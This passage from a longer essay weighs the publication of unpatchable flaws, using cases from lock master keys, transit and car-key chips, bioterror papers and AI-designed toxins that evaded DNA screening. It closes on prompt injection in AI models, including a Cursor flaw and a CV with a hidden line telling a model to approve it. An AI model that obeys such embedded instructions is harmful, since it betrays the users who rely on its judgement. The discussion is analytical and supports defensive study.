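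## Locks, transit cards and car keys: what happened when the flaws were published

Door locks, transit cards and car keys stay in use for years, and their makers cannot repair them remotely. An owner who learns of a design flaw usually has to buy a replacement. People were arguing about whether to publish such flaws long before AI, and four disputes between 1851 and 2015 give some evidence of what a warning achieves when no patch follows.

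### Hobbs and the London lockmakers

In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition and announced that he could pick the Detector, a lock Chubb had patented in 1818 and the public thought was tamper-proof. According to Mental Floss' *The Man Who Picked Victorian London's Unpickable Lock*, he opened it in 25 minutes in front of onlookers, then did it again in seven. He later opened a lock that Bramah, another famous maker, had challenged anyone to pick. That took him 51 hours over 16 days.

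Some people thought that discussing the faults of locks openly would teach dishonest people how to steal. Hobbs and George Dodd rejected this in their *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853). "Rogues are very keen in their profession", they wrote, and already know much more than locksmiths could teach them. Hobbs worked for a New York lock company and profited from the publicity, so he was not a neutral judge.

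English makers improved their locks after Hobbs picked them. The improvements didn't help people who already had a Detector lock on the door, and it is unclear how many burglars learned anything from Hobbs.

### Blaze and the master key

Blaze (2003) pointed out in *Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)* that locksmiths gave computer security researchers the idea that publishing weaknesses improves security, then went back to keeping secrets. Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, had just published a weakness in the locksmiths' locks.

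Many offices, schools and blocks of flats use master-keyed locks. Each lock opens with its own key and also with a master key, so that a caretaker needs to carry only one. Blaze (2002) wondered whether code-breaking methods would work on something without a computer in it. He found that anyone with one ordinary key and access to the lock it opened could work out the master key for the whole building. In *Cryptology and Physical Security*, he describes trying this at a range of schools and businesses with their managers' permission. The attack worked every time, generally within minutes. It left no evidence, and the materials cost less than two dollars.

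The weakness came from the usual way of making a lock accept two keys, so a locksmith could not repair it by replacing a faulty part. Blaze (2003) wrote in his public fact sheet, *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys. As partial fixes, he suggested that owners buy one of the few designs that resisted the attack, choose locks whose uncut keys were hard to obtain, or divide a building's locks into smaller groups with separate master keys. Owners who gave up master keys could keep copies of the ordinary keys in a locked cabinet.

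Blaze finished the research in the autumn of 2002 and, by his account, first circulated the details quietly among locksmiths, police and security specialists. He published the fact sheet in January 2003 because there was some evidence that the details had reached criminals. He thought that nobody could keep the secret any longer and that warning everyone would now do more good than harm. His paper may have been public before the fact sheet came out, because it has a 2002 number in a public archive of cryptography research. *The New York Times* reported the attack a week after the fact sheet.

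Blaze published when he did because the secret would not last much longer, but he also had a broader argument that would have applied even if the secret had been safe. In *Keep it secret, stupid!* (Blaze, 2003), an essay written three days after the newspaper story, he said that the trade had known of the weakness for over half a century and had not warned its customers. (An earlier version of the essay, quoted in the press, gave the figure as a century.) Some lock designs resisted the attack completely, but customers who had never heard of it had no reason to ask for them, and those designs disappeared from the market while people went on buying weaker ones.

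The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed. In *Locks and Full Disclosure* (2003), he argued that secrecy stopped people from assessing their own risk, and that many customers might have done without master keys had they known of the flaw, even if no safer design existed. He also thought secrecy had failed, because criminals had passed the technique around for decades. His example was a thief who made his own master key to a set of safe-deposit boxes in 1994 and stole $1.5 million in jewels. Schneier does not say how the thief made the key, so the theft is better evidence that master keys attract thieves than that criminals knew this technique.

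The argument about the market is plausible, but Blaze had no sales figures to support it. His paper also gives another reason buyers might have passed over the safer designs. The best known, the master ring lock, needs special hardware, and someone who has no key but can take a lock apart can attack it more easily than an ordinary master-keyed lock. Some customers may have had good reasons to choose the common design, but they had heard of only one of the two risks, so they could hardly weigh them against each other.

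### What the locksmiths said

Locksmiths sent Blaze angry letters, most of which complained that everyone in the trade already knew about the attack and that it was too dangerous to publish. These complaints are compatible, though Blaze thought they contradicted each other, because a method that every locksmith knows can still be unknown to a tenant with a grudge. Whether publication did harm depended on how many people like that learned of the attack, and the locksmiths' letters could not show this.

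Representatives of two lockmakers made a more careful case in Windle's *Key Control Gains New Urgency*, an article for building managers. Lloyd Seliber, a training manager at Schlage, considered the attack one of the lesser risks of master keying and worried more that somebody would have a real master key copied at a shop. Clyde Roberson of Medeco, which makes high-security locks, said an attacker would need to know how the manufacturer cut its keys, which a motivated person could learn, but not easily. Both men recommended locks whose blank keys the manufacturer supplies only through selected dealers. Roberson said nobody could carry out the attack without a blank.

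Blaze did not think this solved the problem, since other suppliers sold many of the "restricted" blanks and an attacker could often make one. But he told Windle that restricted locks were a big improvement on ordinary ones and that high-security locks were better still, so the disagreement about remedies was fairly small. Publication also led to Windle's article, which appeared within about two months of the fact sheet in a magazine for people who buy locks and explained the risk and what to buy instead.

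Some locksmiths had already been disclosing the weakness privately to individual customers. Darlington (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed*, recalls that at the locksmiths' annual convention in Las Vegas, he and his colleagues worked out their hotel's master key by comparing several guests' keys. Showing a hotel's managers how insecure their locks were could win a locksmith the contract to replace all of them. This supports Blaze's claim that customers who know about the weakness will pay for something better. However, customers whom no locksmith approached would have heard nothing.

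### Three questions from Bram Cohen

Besides locksmiths, Blaze's critics included Bram Cohen, a programmer who said he was not defending secrecy but thought Blaze was claiming too much. In a mailing-list reply, Cohen (2003) asked why Blaze had not checked with a locksmith before calling the attack new, whether he had compared the production costs of different kinds of lock, and whether he knew how burglars usually get in.

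Blaze called the attack new in his paper but added in a footnote that other people had surely discovered it before. In the February 2003 version, he also thanked Seliber for his comments, so he had spoken to at least one expert locksmith by then, though perhaps not before he first circulated the paper.

Seliber told Windle that almost every American manufacturer made a lock with controlled blanks and that buyers could find competitive offers, but neither gave a price. If the safer locks cost much more, customers might have kept buying the weak ones even after reading Blaze's paper.

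Burglary is the hardest issue for both sides. Darlington joked that nine times out of ten, if the front door is locked, a second-floor window is open. If so, publishing the attack gave burglars little they needed, and the locksmiths were too alarmed. But a better lock would not have kept many burglars out either, so the warning was worth less than Blaze supposed. The attack was probably most dangerous to people whose attacker already had a key and wanted to leave no trace, such as a tenant whose neighbour was stalking her.

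Neither Blaze nor the locksmiths produced figures on break-ins with home-made master keys, before or after 2003. Such figures would be hard to collect, because an intruder who opens a door with a working key leaves nothing to show how the key was made. The attack multiplier for the best-known lock disclosure of modern times is therefore unknown.

Two decades later, in a series of social media posts, Blaze recalled death threats and a trade magazine that ran monthly editorials denouncing him. The locksmiths' argument, as he summarised it, was that a fix would cost so much that everyone was better off if nobody talked about it. He said he could see their point, though he rejected it, and he accepted that their silence had "kind of worked" for about a hundred years. One reader doubted that it had worked, because men with a locksmith friend had probably been terrorising former partners without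 anyone hearing of it. Blaze said he had no regrets. Weak locks were evidently still in people's homes after twenty years of publicity, since he said that whenever he finds a friend living behind a master-keyed lock, he makes them change it for one with a single key.

He could perhaps have published the warning without the method. But the paper notes that the attack becomes rather obvious once someone applies basic cryptographic techniques to a lock, so a specialist would have known where to look from the warning alone, while an untrained tenant would have learned much less from it.

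### The Dutch transit card

Makers of electronic products have been more willing than locksmiths to go to court. In 2008 researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen found that they could recover the secret keys of the MIFARE Classic, a contactless chip used in the new Dutch transit card, London's Oyster card and many building passes. Someone with the keys could copy a card. According to the group's summary, reproduced by djtechnocrat (2008), the risk is especially serious where every card and reader shares the same key, as may happen in a building's entry system.

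In March 2008, Radboud University Nijmegen told the Dutch government and the manufacturer, NXP, in confidence about the flaws, and withheld the details from everyone else. In June it sent NXP the paper it planned to publish in October, and NXP asked a court to stop publication. According to the Dutch trade publication Computable, the university had offered to let an arbitrator decide the publication date, but NXP had not accepted.

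An NXP director said the company wanted time for extra security measures before anyone could clone cards on a large scale, according to DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008). This was reasonable, because the chip was in cards, gates and doors that belonged to other organisations. NXP estimated that some of its customers would need months to change their systems and others years, according to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* (2008).

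On 18 July the judge ruled for the university. The judge held that NXP had to show convincingly that a pressing social need justified limiting free expression, and that the researchers had acted with due care. The judge also held that any damage to NXP would result from "the production and sale of a chip that appears to have shortcomings" (as quoted by Silicon Semiconductor), not from the article. The ruling gives a good answer on who was to blame, but it does not establish whether publishing in October would lead to more cloned cards than publishing a year later.

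NXP's case for delaying publication was weak for two reasons. Its slowest customers needed years to upgrade, so a delay of a few months would still have left them exposed. And the secret was already getting out, since another researcher, Karsten Nohl, had worked on breaking the chip's algorithm the year before and told reporters that nobody could really prevent people from publishing such techniques.

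NXP had introduced a successor, the MIFARE Plus, earlier in 2008 and planned to help customers switch to it. Customers could not make the old cards safe but could stop ordering more of them. The press reports date from the weeks around the ruling, which is too early to show how quickly customers switched or how many criminals cloned cards afterwards.

### The car immobiliser

Flavio Garcia, who had helped find the flaws in the MIFARE Classic, was himself sued five years later. He, Roel Verdult and Baris Ege had studied the Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys that is part of the immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting unless the right key is present. The police had told them that some cars were being stolen in ways nobody could explain, probably with devices sold for diagnosing faults. *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer* (Verdult and Garcia, 2015) lists dozens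 of affected models, from the Fiat Punto to a Ferrari, and describes three ways to recover the secret stored in a key. All three required an attacker to get close to both the car and the key, as a parking attendant might.

Two of the three attacks relied on careless settings. Carmakers could correct these in new keys, and a technically skilled owner could block one of the two attacks at home. The third exploited the design of the cipher, the method the chip uses to scramble its messages, so only a new cipher would stop it.

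The researchers told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012 and planned to publish in August 2013. Volkswagen heard about the paper only on 23 May 2013 and sued, arguing that the paper would help thieves steal millions of its cars. On 25 June an English judge, Mr Justice Birss, granted a temporary injunction against publishing key parts of it. Communications of the ACM reports that he recognised the value of academic free speech but set against it "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". The researchers had extracted the algorithm from a commercial key-programming product, and he thought its maker had probably obtained the algorithm improperly. According to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, a law student's comment on the case, without that concern he would have had to be very slow to restrain publication.

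The judge sharply criticised the researchers' claim to have practised responsible disclosure, calling it a self-justification. Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson of Royal Holloway, University of London, replied in a critique that barnoldlaw (2013) reproduces at length. They wrote that researchers typically allow six weeks for a software flaw and six months for a hardware flaw, and sometimes longer if there is no simple fix and the impact is very serious. These researchers had allowed nine months. Carolina and Paterson thought the judge had overlooked that responsible disclosure includes setting a publication date in advance. They also noted that the algorithm's secrecy gave little protection, because a laboratory could have extracted it from the chip for about €50,000.

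Their critique is persuasive about the researchers' conduct but less persuasive about the outcome. The deadline could pressure the chip manufacturer, but the carmakers had to change the cars. One of the largest carmakers learned of the problem less than three months before publication, although the researchers had reasonably expected the manufacturer to pass on the news. When a product has a long supply chain, a private warning to one company may not reach anyone who can act on it.

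Verdult gave a talk at the conference in 2013 without the technical content, and the paper appeared two years late. King and Henderson (2015) announced its publication in *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair*. According to Bitdefender (2015), the published version left out only one sentence of the original, and software containing the algorithm had been online since 2009. The missing sentence described part of the chip's calculations. The researchers also withheld the tools they had built to carry out the attacks, but offered a software library that owners could use to check and lock their own keys. By 2015, then, their approach was close to publishing the warning while restricting part of the method.

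It is hard to tell what the two years of silence achieved. Verdult and Garcia understood that the manufacturer had taken measures against the two attacks that relied on bad settings. They were surprised that carmakers were still reluctant to move to chips with a well-tested cipher, even though the switch would add at most a dollar to the price of a car costing $50,000 or more. The Conversation's *Why there must be freedom to publish flaws and security vulnerabilities* points out that no simple update could replace the cipher in existing cars. Verdult and Garcia give no figures for thefts that used their methods during or after the injunction.

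### Installed products and the next purchase

In these disputes, the people who opposed publication were mostly thinking about products already in use, while those who favored it were thinking about products that customers had yet to buy. Both groups had a point, and who was right depends largely on the length of time considered.

Suppose that locks last 20 years, that owners replace them at a steady rate, and that every replacement resists the attack once the flaw is public. After three years, 15% of locks are safe, and the average over those years is 7.5%. Publication then reduces harm over that period only if attacks rise by less than about 8%, nearly as strict a limit as the 7% for the social weakness in the earlier calculation. Over 20 years, half of the locks are safe on average, so publication reduces harm if attacks less than double. If only half of buyers choose the safer lock, attacks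 must rise by less than about 33% over the same 20 years.

Publishing a flaw like this therefore does harm early and good later. Keeping it secret avoids the early harm but adds to the later harm, because vulnerable products continue to be sold and stay in use for years. Someone who bought a car with a Megamos key in 2014 could not have learned from the researchers' paper that a better chip cost a dollar more, and may still have been driving the car in 2024. This favours publishing a flaw early in a product's commercial life, when most units are still unsold. It is a weak reason to publish once the product is no longer on sale.

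Some weaknesses that involve human judgement are also in products that buyers will eventually replace. For example, a bank that identifies callers by their voices will one day buy a new system. Blaze's argument about the market applies here, since a bank that has never heard of cloned voices has no reason to pay for a different check. A published test of these systems could influence future contracts, even if no bank removed its current system.

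Parents can replace a flawed lock, transit card or car key, but they can't buy better hearing to tell their daughter's real voice from a fake. There is no seller to pressure, no safer design to buy, and no date by which the old model will have worn out. The same is true of immune systems, which is one reason biologists' disputes over pathogen papers are harder. The closest equivalent to replacing old hardware is staff turnover, since an employer can train each new clerk never to accept a voice as proof of identity, but families have no similar turnover.

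In principle, a warning about cloned voices could work faster than a warning about locks, because people can change a habit sooner than they would replace a lock that lasts 20 years. But a safer lock protects its owner even if they forget why they bought it, while a family that forgets its safe word is no longer protected. Voice-cloning software also keeps improving, whereas the attack that the safer lock resists stays the same for as long as the lock is on the door.

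## Biology: publishing when no treatment or screen exists

Nobody can replace an immune system the way they can replace a weak lock, so after a new pathogen or toxin appears, people remain exposed until someone has developed a treatment or vaccine and got it to them. Covid-19 shows how long this can take even when nearly everything goes well. Britain gave its first vaccine dose outside a trial eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. That was extremely fast, and researchers had a head start from years of work on related viruses.

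Suppose a vaccine prevents 90% of the harm to people who take it, 60% of people take it, and it arrives 11 months into a three-year period. By the earlier break-even calculation, publishing a dangerous result reduces harm only if attacks stay below 1.6 times their previous frequency. Even this limit is probably too high, because an epidemic can do most of its damage before the vaccine is ready. Fraud already happens every day, whereas a deliberate epidemic may never happen. If almost nobody can cause one today, a paper that enables a few hundred more people to try could multiply the risk many times.

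When no treatment exists, defenders can sometimes screen out the danger before it reaches anyone. Dairies heat milk to kill germs, and synthetic DNA companies check their orders for dangerous sequences. A screen is more like a software patch than a vaccine is, because a few companies can run it on everyone's behalf.

### The paper on poisoned milk

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled a terrorist attack on the American milk supply with botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, and concluded that it could poison a very large number of people. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) planned to publish the paper in late May. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US health department, asked the journal to hold it back and called it a "road map for terrorists", according to Fox News' *Terrorists May Target Milk Supply*. *Bioterror paper gets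 online* (Check, 2005) reports that PNAS considered his concerns and then published the paper in late June without substantive changes.

By then little was left to keep secret, because drafts had circulated widely and Wein had described the scenario in *The New York Times* in May. Wein told reporters that he had discussed the paper the previous autumn with the dairy industry and with officials from the health department and the White House. He had then sent it to a health official who asked for it, heard nothing back, and assumed there was no problem.

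Alberts (2005), the president of the National Academy of Sciences, defended the decision in *Modeling attacks on the food supply*, an editorial that Reason's *Bioterrorism* quotes at length. He gave two reasons why openness can make a country safer. First, scientists who read a paper can correct it and build on it, and good ideas for defence often come from unexpected people. Someone might, for example, invent a better test for the toxin. Second, state governments and the public need to know about real dangers, and a federal government that relies on secret analyses may badly misjudge them. Alberts also argued that a terrorist could find everything useful in the paper with a simple web search.

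Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association thought this last argument considered too few attackers. In a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006), he wrote that disturbed individuals, as well as organised terrorists, copy crimes from the news. More than 500 newspapers had covered the milk scenario, so it reached many people who would never have searched for it. His evidence on copycats is fairly weak because it relies partly on counts of search results. But research he quotes suggests that news coverage mostly influences how people commit crimes, not whether they want to. If so, the publicity would matter most for someone who already wanted to poison strangers and lacked a method.

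Secrecy had also made the paper less accurate. Government scientists had studied the same threat in the 1950s and found that pasteurisation would inactivate 99% of the toxin. Wein relied instead on research into foods such as canned corn and tomato soup, which suggested that destroying the toxin took much more heat. Detlefsen acknowledged that the milk studies were not public, so Wein could not have used them. Later laboratory tests also found that ordinary pasteurisation destroys almost all of the toxin. Milton Leitenberg, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Maryland, argued in the same volume that Wein had made it look much too easy for terrorists to obtain the toxin and attack with it.

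During the month's delay for private discussion, health officials told the academy that dairies had improved pasteurisation since 2001, and Alberts concluded that the country might be safer than the paper estimated. The delay was therefore useful, although the journal did not change its decision.

The fixes for milk were ordinary, such as locking tanks, putting tamper-evident seals on tankers, and heating the milk more. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could recommend these measures but not require them. According to HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*, Wein and Liu thought voluntary guidelines did not match the severity of the threat. Testing every tanker would have caused false alarms, as would checking telephone calls for cloned voices. An FDA official calculated that a 1% error rate would wrongly flag 10,000 tanker loads a year.

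In 2016, eleven years after Wein and Liu's milk paper, the FDA completed the first rule requiring food companies to have defence plans. The *FSMA Final Rule for Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* covers 3,400 firms but no farms, and gave firms at least three years to comply. The FDA does not mention the milk paper as a reason for the rule, so the paper may not have influenced it. Nobody has publicly reported an attack like the one Wein and Liu described, but such attacks were so rare before 2005 that this is weak evidence that publication was harmless.

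### Two papers on bird flu

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a new body that advises the US government, held its first meeting two days after the milk paper appeared. Its most famous case began in September 2011, when Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference that his laboratory had made the bird flu virus H5N1 contagious among laboratory mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment.

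H5N1 rarely spreads between people, but it often kills those it infects. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites World Health Organization figures of 454 deaths among 860 confirmed cases. It gives the fatality rate as 58%, but those figures imply 53%. The true rate is probably lower still, because doctors are less likely to test people with mild infections.

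In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers' general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board wanted the public to have the warning, though Lewis and colleagues describe its recommendation as advice not to publish. Flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments, and the Dutch government tried to apply export controls to Fouchier's work.

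Redaction failed largely because nobody had arranged how to share the missing parts. Health officials in countries with infected birds needed to know which mutations to look for, but giving the details only to approved people would have meant deciding who qualified across many countries with different laws. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that nobody could build such a system in time, and preferred full publication after a delay. In March the board considered revised manuscripts and supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

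People who opposed publication worried that the modified viruses' sequences would make it much easier for someone to create a dangerous strain. Supporters replied that all the mutations already existed in natural bird flu viruses, though never together in one strain, so a natural strain might acquire them all without human help. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors". On this view, publication helps people who want to cause an epidemic, but secrecy makes the natural virus harder to monitor.

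This is a better argument for publication than the prospect of a faster response to an attack. In the vaccine example above, if monitoring let manufacturers deliver two months sooner, the break-even multiplier would rise only from 1.6 to about 1.7. But that calculation counts only deliberate attacks, and monitoring also helps to contain natural epidemics. How much it helps depends on whether health agencies regularly sequence samples from birds and act on what they find. Lewis and colleagues consider the dispute largely unresolved. The lasting change was that the US government adopted policies for vetting such experiments before funding them.

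### A toxin without an antitoxin

In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin. They found that the antitoxins for the seven known types did not neutralise it, so they asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to let them publish without the toxin's genetic sequence. The journal agreed because nobody had yet developed an antitoxin that worked. This almost exactly follows the rule of withholding information until a countermeasure exists.

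The reason for withholding turned out to be wrong. Other laboratories obtained strains of the bacterium that produces the toxin and found that the toxin's structure resembled a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The journal printed their results in 2016. Until then, anyone planning for an outbreak might have believed that doctors had no treatment.

Lewis and colleagues think the secrecy probably slowed work on countermeasures by limiting how many groups could study the toxin. They judge that the worst likely outcome of disclosure was a new terror weapon, not a global catastrophe, and that at least limited disclosure may have been better. The historical evidence supports limited disclosure more than full publication, because the laboratories that corrected the mistake did so after receiving samples and did not need the sequence to be public. The researchers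 who first withheld the sequence could have sent it to several expert groups from the start and asked them to check the claim about antitoxins.

A commentary published with the new results argued that withholding dangerous details can be ethical, but that scientists must also let others work on defences. It described holding back competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons as unethical. Outsiders can't easily rule out such reasons, because a laboratory that withholds a sequence for safety also gets a head start on studying it.

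### Deciding before the experiment

Lewis and colleagues offer three pieces of advice to people who produce or oversee biological research:

- Predict which work is likely to produce hazardous information, and decide how to handle it before doing the work.
- Describe how much the information would help people who want to protect others and people who want to harm them.
- Disclose it in the way that puts plausible attackers at the greatest disadvantage.

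The first piece of advice addresses a recurring problem in these disputes. By the time a paper is ready to print, trying to suppress it can backfire, as Bostrom warned, and the researchers may already have told many colleagues, as Wein and Fouchier had. A funder or laboratory that plans ahead can still choose a safer experiment or agree on who will receive the details.

To judge how dangerous a result is, Lewis and colleagues compare a biological attack to a puzzle. Publishing one piece matters less when many others are still missing. The most dangerous piece is the one that is hardest to find, which may be a practical technique instead of a research finding. A result is also more dangerous if it makes up for something attackers lack, such as money or laboratory skill. The danger can grow as equipment gets cheaper, so researchers should consider future conditions as well as present ones.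 Like Shevlane and Dafoe, Lewis and colleagues consider who the attackers are, since unskilled people may be able to use a simple discovery they would never have made themselves.

People can apply these considerations and still disagree, as they did over an experiment with mousepox. Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations created a form of the virus that killed vaccinated mice, and published their work in 2001. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the finding raised the possibility of a smallpox virus that could defeat the vaccine. The Australian government favoured publication partly because another team might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone was not enough and prompted work on smallpox drugs. Lewis and colleagues are more doubtful. They think the result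 gave attackers much more of what they would need than the botulinum sequence would have, and that the worst outcome could threaten civilisation, so publishing it to raise the alarm needed a stronger justification.

Their advice is sensible but leaves most of the hard judgement to the reader. They recommend caution when the danger is uncertain, because underestimating a catastrophe is worse than overestimating it. They also say that information that clarifies the danger is very valuable. These two principles conflicted in the botulinum case, because the cautious choice delayed the tests that would have clarified the danger.

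They also suggest ways to publish that hinder attackers without formal secrecy, such as using technical language, not drawing attention to possible misuse, and relying on the practical know-how that papers rarely describe. They accept that these barriers may weaken as science becomes more accessible. Chatbots already make technical language less of a barrier, though it is harder to say how much they reduce the need for laboratory practice.

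### Updating the screen before publishing

Screening by companies that make DNA to order is one of the few biological defences that can work like a software patch. The companies' software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and staff review the matches. Companies may also check who the customer is and whether the stated research is plausible. One weakness, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, is that this method partly depends on dangerous sequences still resembling those in the databases.

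AI protein design tools can produce sequences that look different from an existing protein's but may do the same thing. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used such tools to redesign a known toxin. According to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they and the biochemist David Baker sent the sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all the potentially harmful sequences passed screening. At a workshop that October, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, held up a copy of their early paper and told them they probably should not distribute it.

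They spent the next ten months working discreetly with screening companies and biosecurity experts on an update. DNA companies around the world received it before the public heard of the problem. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes the work as adapted from emergency response in computer security. *Science* published the results on 2 October 2025.

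The update made the screens much better, but they still missed some variants. The full test covered more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that the updated tools caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to work like the original toxins. Computer simulations predicted which variants were likely to work, but nobody made the proteins to test whether they were toxic. The number of working toxins that could pass the screens might therefore be much smaller than the number of missed variants.

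The protein researchers published the warning and the results, but put the sensitive data and some of the code under tiered access. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, reviews requests and can share material with legitimate researchers. The experts discussing bird flu in 2012 thought nobody could set up this kind of arrangement in time, but the protein researchers had months to prepare it.

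Screening companies continued to improve their tools afterwards. A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested whether four of the updated tools could still recognise redesigned sequences in small fragments. Two did so reliably without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades.

Even so, the defence covers only companies that screen. Suppose 80% of DNA orders go to companies whose tools catch 97% of dangerous sequences. If attackers chose companies at random, screening would stop about 78% of their orders. But an attacker who knows which companies don't screen can order from one of them, so the share of orders screened matters less than how easily attackers can find such a company. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* proposes free, automated screening that keeps orders private, partly because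 countries have hesitated to regulate their own companies for fear of putting them at a competitive disadvantage.

It also predicts that screening will restrict access to pandemic agents for perhaps many years, while protein design gradually makes it less effective. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the harder task is predicting which proteins that do not yet exist would be dangerous. A screen that relies on resemblance to known threats will need repeated updates, much like antivirus software.

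Waiting for a countermeasure worked in this case because a small group of companies could build it, the researchers could tell them privately, and everyone could recognise when the update was ready. The botulinum researchers also waited for a countermeasure, but withholding the sequence made one harder to develop. For bird flu, no single product would have made the details safe to publish, so a rule of waiting might have kept them secret indefinitely. Researchers who withhold a biological result should therefore give it to people who can work on a defence, and decide what would end the restriction. If nothing could end it in a reasonable time, they should justify it as permanent secrecy.

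### A warning against mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which had not been created and for which there was no countermeasure. Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed or right-handed form, and all known life uses the same forms for its proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists argued that immune systems, which often recognise invaders by the shape of their molecules, might fail to detect one, and that viruses and other natural predators might not be able to attack it. In the worst case, it could spread through people, animals and plants across the world.

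They thought building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. They recommended that nobody create one, and that funders refuse to support the goal, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up that work.

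Publishing made sense here even without a treatment, because the main defence was for scientists not to do the research. Only a few laboratories could make real progress, and they depended on a few funders, so a warning could reach all of them while the technology was still immature. This defence is very cheap compared with a vaccine, but it works only if everyone capable of building the organism cooperates.

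A warning like this can also lead people to pursue the danger it describes. Lewis and colleagues report that the international interwar ban on biological weapons helped persuade Japan that such weapons were useful, and that American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. A government might conclude that mirror bacteria were worth investigating. But they would be a poor weapon for most governments, since they could infect the attacker's own population and crops. The idea of mirror life was also decades old, so the new information was mainly about the danger, which gives most scientists a reason to stop.

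In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where to set limits, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on creating mirror cells. Scientists disagree mainly about research that stops short of making a whole organism. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could make such molecules more cheaply but would also be a major step towards a mirror bacterium. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* that mirror organisms are still a long way off and that restrictions should not stop valuable molecular research.

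The warning's effect is hard to judge because no laboratory was close to making a mirror bacterium. Earlier attempts at restraint had mixed results. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and largely kept to the pause until they agreed on safety rules the next year. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use gene editing to create babies until scientists had settled the safety questions. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created gene-edited babies. Restraint over mirror life would likewise fail if a single group succeeded in making it.

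The warning against making mirror bacteria has a better chance of working than one against making gene-edited embryos, because mirror bacteria are currently much harder to make. They also offer little profit, whereas a company can sell voice-cloning software today and has little reason to stop because of a warning about fraud. But if AI and cheaper laboratory methods let smaller groups do work that now takes large teams, funders will have fewer ways to prevent it, and scientists will have to rely on rules that governments can enforce.

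## AI models: weaknesses and capabilities that developers cannot remove

Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, so scientists can still decide not to. AI developers have already released models with weaknesses and abilities that they cannot take back out. People often call all of these vulnerabilities, although different people can act on each:

- A product flaw is a mistake in one deployed system, and its maker can correct it.
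- A design weakness comes from the way a whole class of models works, so every product built on those models has it.
- A harmful capability is something a model does well, such as copying a voice or finding software bugs, that also helps criminals.

One incident can involve both a product flaw and a design weakness. *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a flaw in Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, that let attackers tamper with the tool's environment so that commands it approved automatically ran their code. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and Cursor's developer can change how automatic approval works. But the article also reports that prompt injection connects most incidents of this kind. It draws on a report by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance,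 which links prompt injection to six of the ten main risks for AI agents (programs that use a model to take actions such as sending email). Fixing one product closes one route for attackers but leaves this shared weakness in place.

### Why prompt injection may never go away

The best-known argument that nobody can patch prompt injection is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. The centre's technical director for platforms research, identified only as David C, wrote it for security professionals who, in his experience, mistook prompt injection for an old problem they knew how to fix.

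The old problem concerns databases, which take commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor to a website types text into a form and the database runs it as a command, which can expose or alter every record. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database never runs that text.

A language model has no separation between instructions and data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any document the model reads all become one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and the model predicts the next token. David C imagines a recruiter who asks a model whether a CV meets a job's requirements. If the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, nothing in the model's design marks that sentence as text to assess rather than an instruction to obey.

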